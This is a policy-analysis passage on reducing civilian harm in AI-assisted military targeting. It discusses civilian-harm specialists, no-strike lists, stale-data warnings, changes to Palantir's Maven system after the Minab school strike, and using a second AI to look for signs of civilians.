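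The case for these specialists rests on judgement and experience. No trial has given the same targets to staffs with and without them and counted the harm each foresaw. Current and former officials believe the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths, but some of them had lost their jobs in the cuts. Adm. Frank Bradley, who led the Joint Special Operations Command, ordered changes after his team of three reviewed past strikes, according to Bryant. This is some evidence that commanders can find the work useful, but there are no published figures on whether it saved lives.

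Critics say that the law and existing procedures already protect civilians, and that extra oversight could make commanders hesitate. The first objection overlooks a gap in the collateral damage procedure, which has no term for a town's loss of water. The second is more serious. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations in Afghanistan, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that restrictive rules once led American forces to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. He asked how many people had died as a result. He also said that during the war against Islamic State, planners had told him that target approval could take more than 45 days.

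Specialists need not cause delays like that if they start early. If a staff has 1,000 fixed targets and a specialist needs an hour for each, ten specialists could finish in two and a half working weeks, and one in 25. Former staff told ProPublica that, under the old system, they would have begun planning to protect civilians months before the war.

This does not help with a target nobody expected. The officer with the substation has only ten minutes, and a specialist who has never studied the area may be unable to answer in time. But if a specialist had mapped the local grid in advance, the officer could learn about the pumps in a short phone call.

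Even without a map, waiting can sometimes be less risky than it seems. Houston Cantwell, a retired general, described flying over an American convoy under fire in an Afghan town in 2010. The rules would have allowed him to bomb the buildings the shots were coming from, but he held back because he feared for the people nearby. The enemy fire did not seem to be hitting much, and a gunship arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions.

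Deptula argues that tools designed for counter-insurgency would be little use in a war with China, which could involve thousands of targets a day. His example is a commander in a deep bunker with no civilians nearby. But he also expects the targets to include infrastructure, where downstream effects are most likely. A Pentagon official quoted in the same article thought acting faster would put civilians at much higher risk.

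### No-strike lists and old records

A no-strike list can alert an operator who knows nothing about the area, if the list is up to date. Palantir has software that requires operators to search the global no-strike list, and any other data the commander chooses, for civilian buildings within a set distance of a target. A Palantir engineer told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the commander decides how widely and how often to search. Such a search could have helped in Minab if a list had included the school.

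It would be much less useful for the substation. A one-mile search would miss a pumping station five miles away, and a ten-mile search would find it along with every school and clinic in the town, without showing which of them depend on the substation. The software would have to search along power lines and water pipes, which requires a different calculation and different data.

A warning about old data might have helped more in Minab, because Albergotti reported that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to suspect anything. No published trial has tested such warnings in targeting. They would be easy to display, but officers may learn to ignore them if few reveal a problem. For example, if only two of 200 sites with old records have become civilian buildings, 99 per cent of the warnings will reveal no problem.

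Time pressure could make over-reliance worse, although *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that its effect on automation bias seems to depend on the task. In an experiment by Cao and co-workers (2023), people with less time for their final decision stayed closer to the AI's suggestion, while those with longer to look at the problem before seeing the suggestion trusted their own judgement more. This suggests that officers should study a target before the tool recommends it, instead of reading warnings at the last minute.

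The staff could also make the warnings rarer and harder to ignore. Software could compare old and new images and issue a warning only when a fence, entrance or playground had appeared. If it flagged ten sites, including both civilian buildings, one warning in five would be correct. The system could then block approval until someone had looked at a recent picture. This would cause some delay, and a commander in a hurry could still order staff to record the check without doing it. In Minab, senior officers reportedly went ahead despite a general warning, so who has the power to lift a block matters as much as the warning.

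Central Command worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to a September 2026 Bloomberg report summarized in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff also use more public information and follow stricter procedures for reviewing planned targets before a strike.

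These changes address the apparent cause of the Minab strike, but Maven still cannot correct the official databases. If it flags a school that a database lists as a military site, the false entry will remain until someone changes it, and other systems may keep using it. Central Command has not published how many errors the new version catches, how many it misses or how often analysts dismiss its warnings. The changes also seem to concern what a building is used for. They would not tell an officer which people depend on a substation that really does power a railway.

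### A second AI that looks for civilians

Another option is to have one AI recommend targets and a separate one look for reasons not to attack them. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want an automated check against public maps, which would send anything odd to a person. Palantir has demonstrated a tool that looks for signs of civilians in more news reports, photographs and social media posts than a person could review during a modern targeting cycle. The user can then confirm or reject what it finds.

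The trial by Qazi and colleagues is encouraging because its traffic light was in effect a second opinion from three other models. But researchers had planted the errors in ChatGPT's advice, and these should be easier for other models to spot than mistakes those models would make themselves.

A second model may also have the same gaps in its data. Three models from different companies will probably all rely on an old record if it is their only source. A single model with a new photograph might detect the playground, so different data probably matter more than different models. Wars also tend to cut off the data that would reveal civilians. Iran had an internet blackout during the early weeks of the war, so a lack of social media posts from a building would have been weak evidence that it was empty.

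The second AI might also rely too much on the first. *Trusting the Tool* examines this problem in software security, where language models look for flaws in code that another program has already reported on. It tests remedies borrowed from research on people, including having the model commit to an answer before it receives the other program's report. One military version would be to ask the second AI what a building is and what depends on it, without telling it that anyone has recommended an attack.

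Larry Lewis, the former adviser on civilian harm, has argued that AI can help prevent such harm if armed forces ask for features designed to do so. Shabibi found no evidence that early versions of Maven reduced harm in Somalia. But those versions mainly looked for possible targets, so that finding is weak evidence against software built to look for schools. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns to reduce civilian casualties, thinks AI could also predict damage to essential infrastructure more accurately.

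Palantir's demonstrations suggest that Lewis is right about what is technically possible, but the company was already showing its checks for civilian buildings in 2025, before the Minab strike. It is not publicly known whether anyone ran them on the school, or which data they would have searched. If an armed force wants officers to learn about the town's water, it would have to pay for a map of the pumps and their power supply, and require that the map be searched before anyone approves a strike on the grid.
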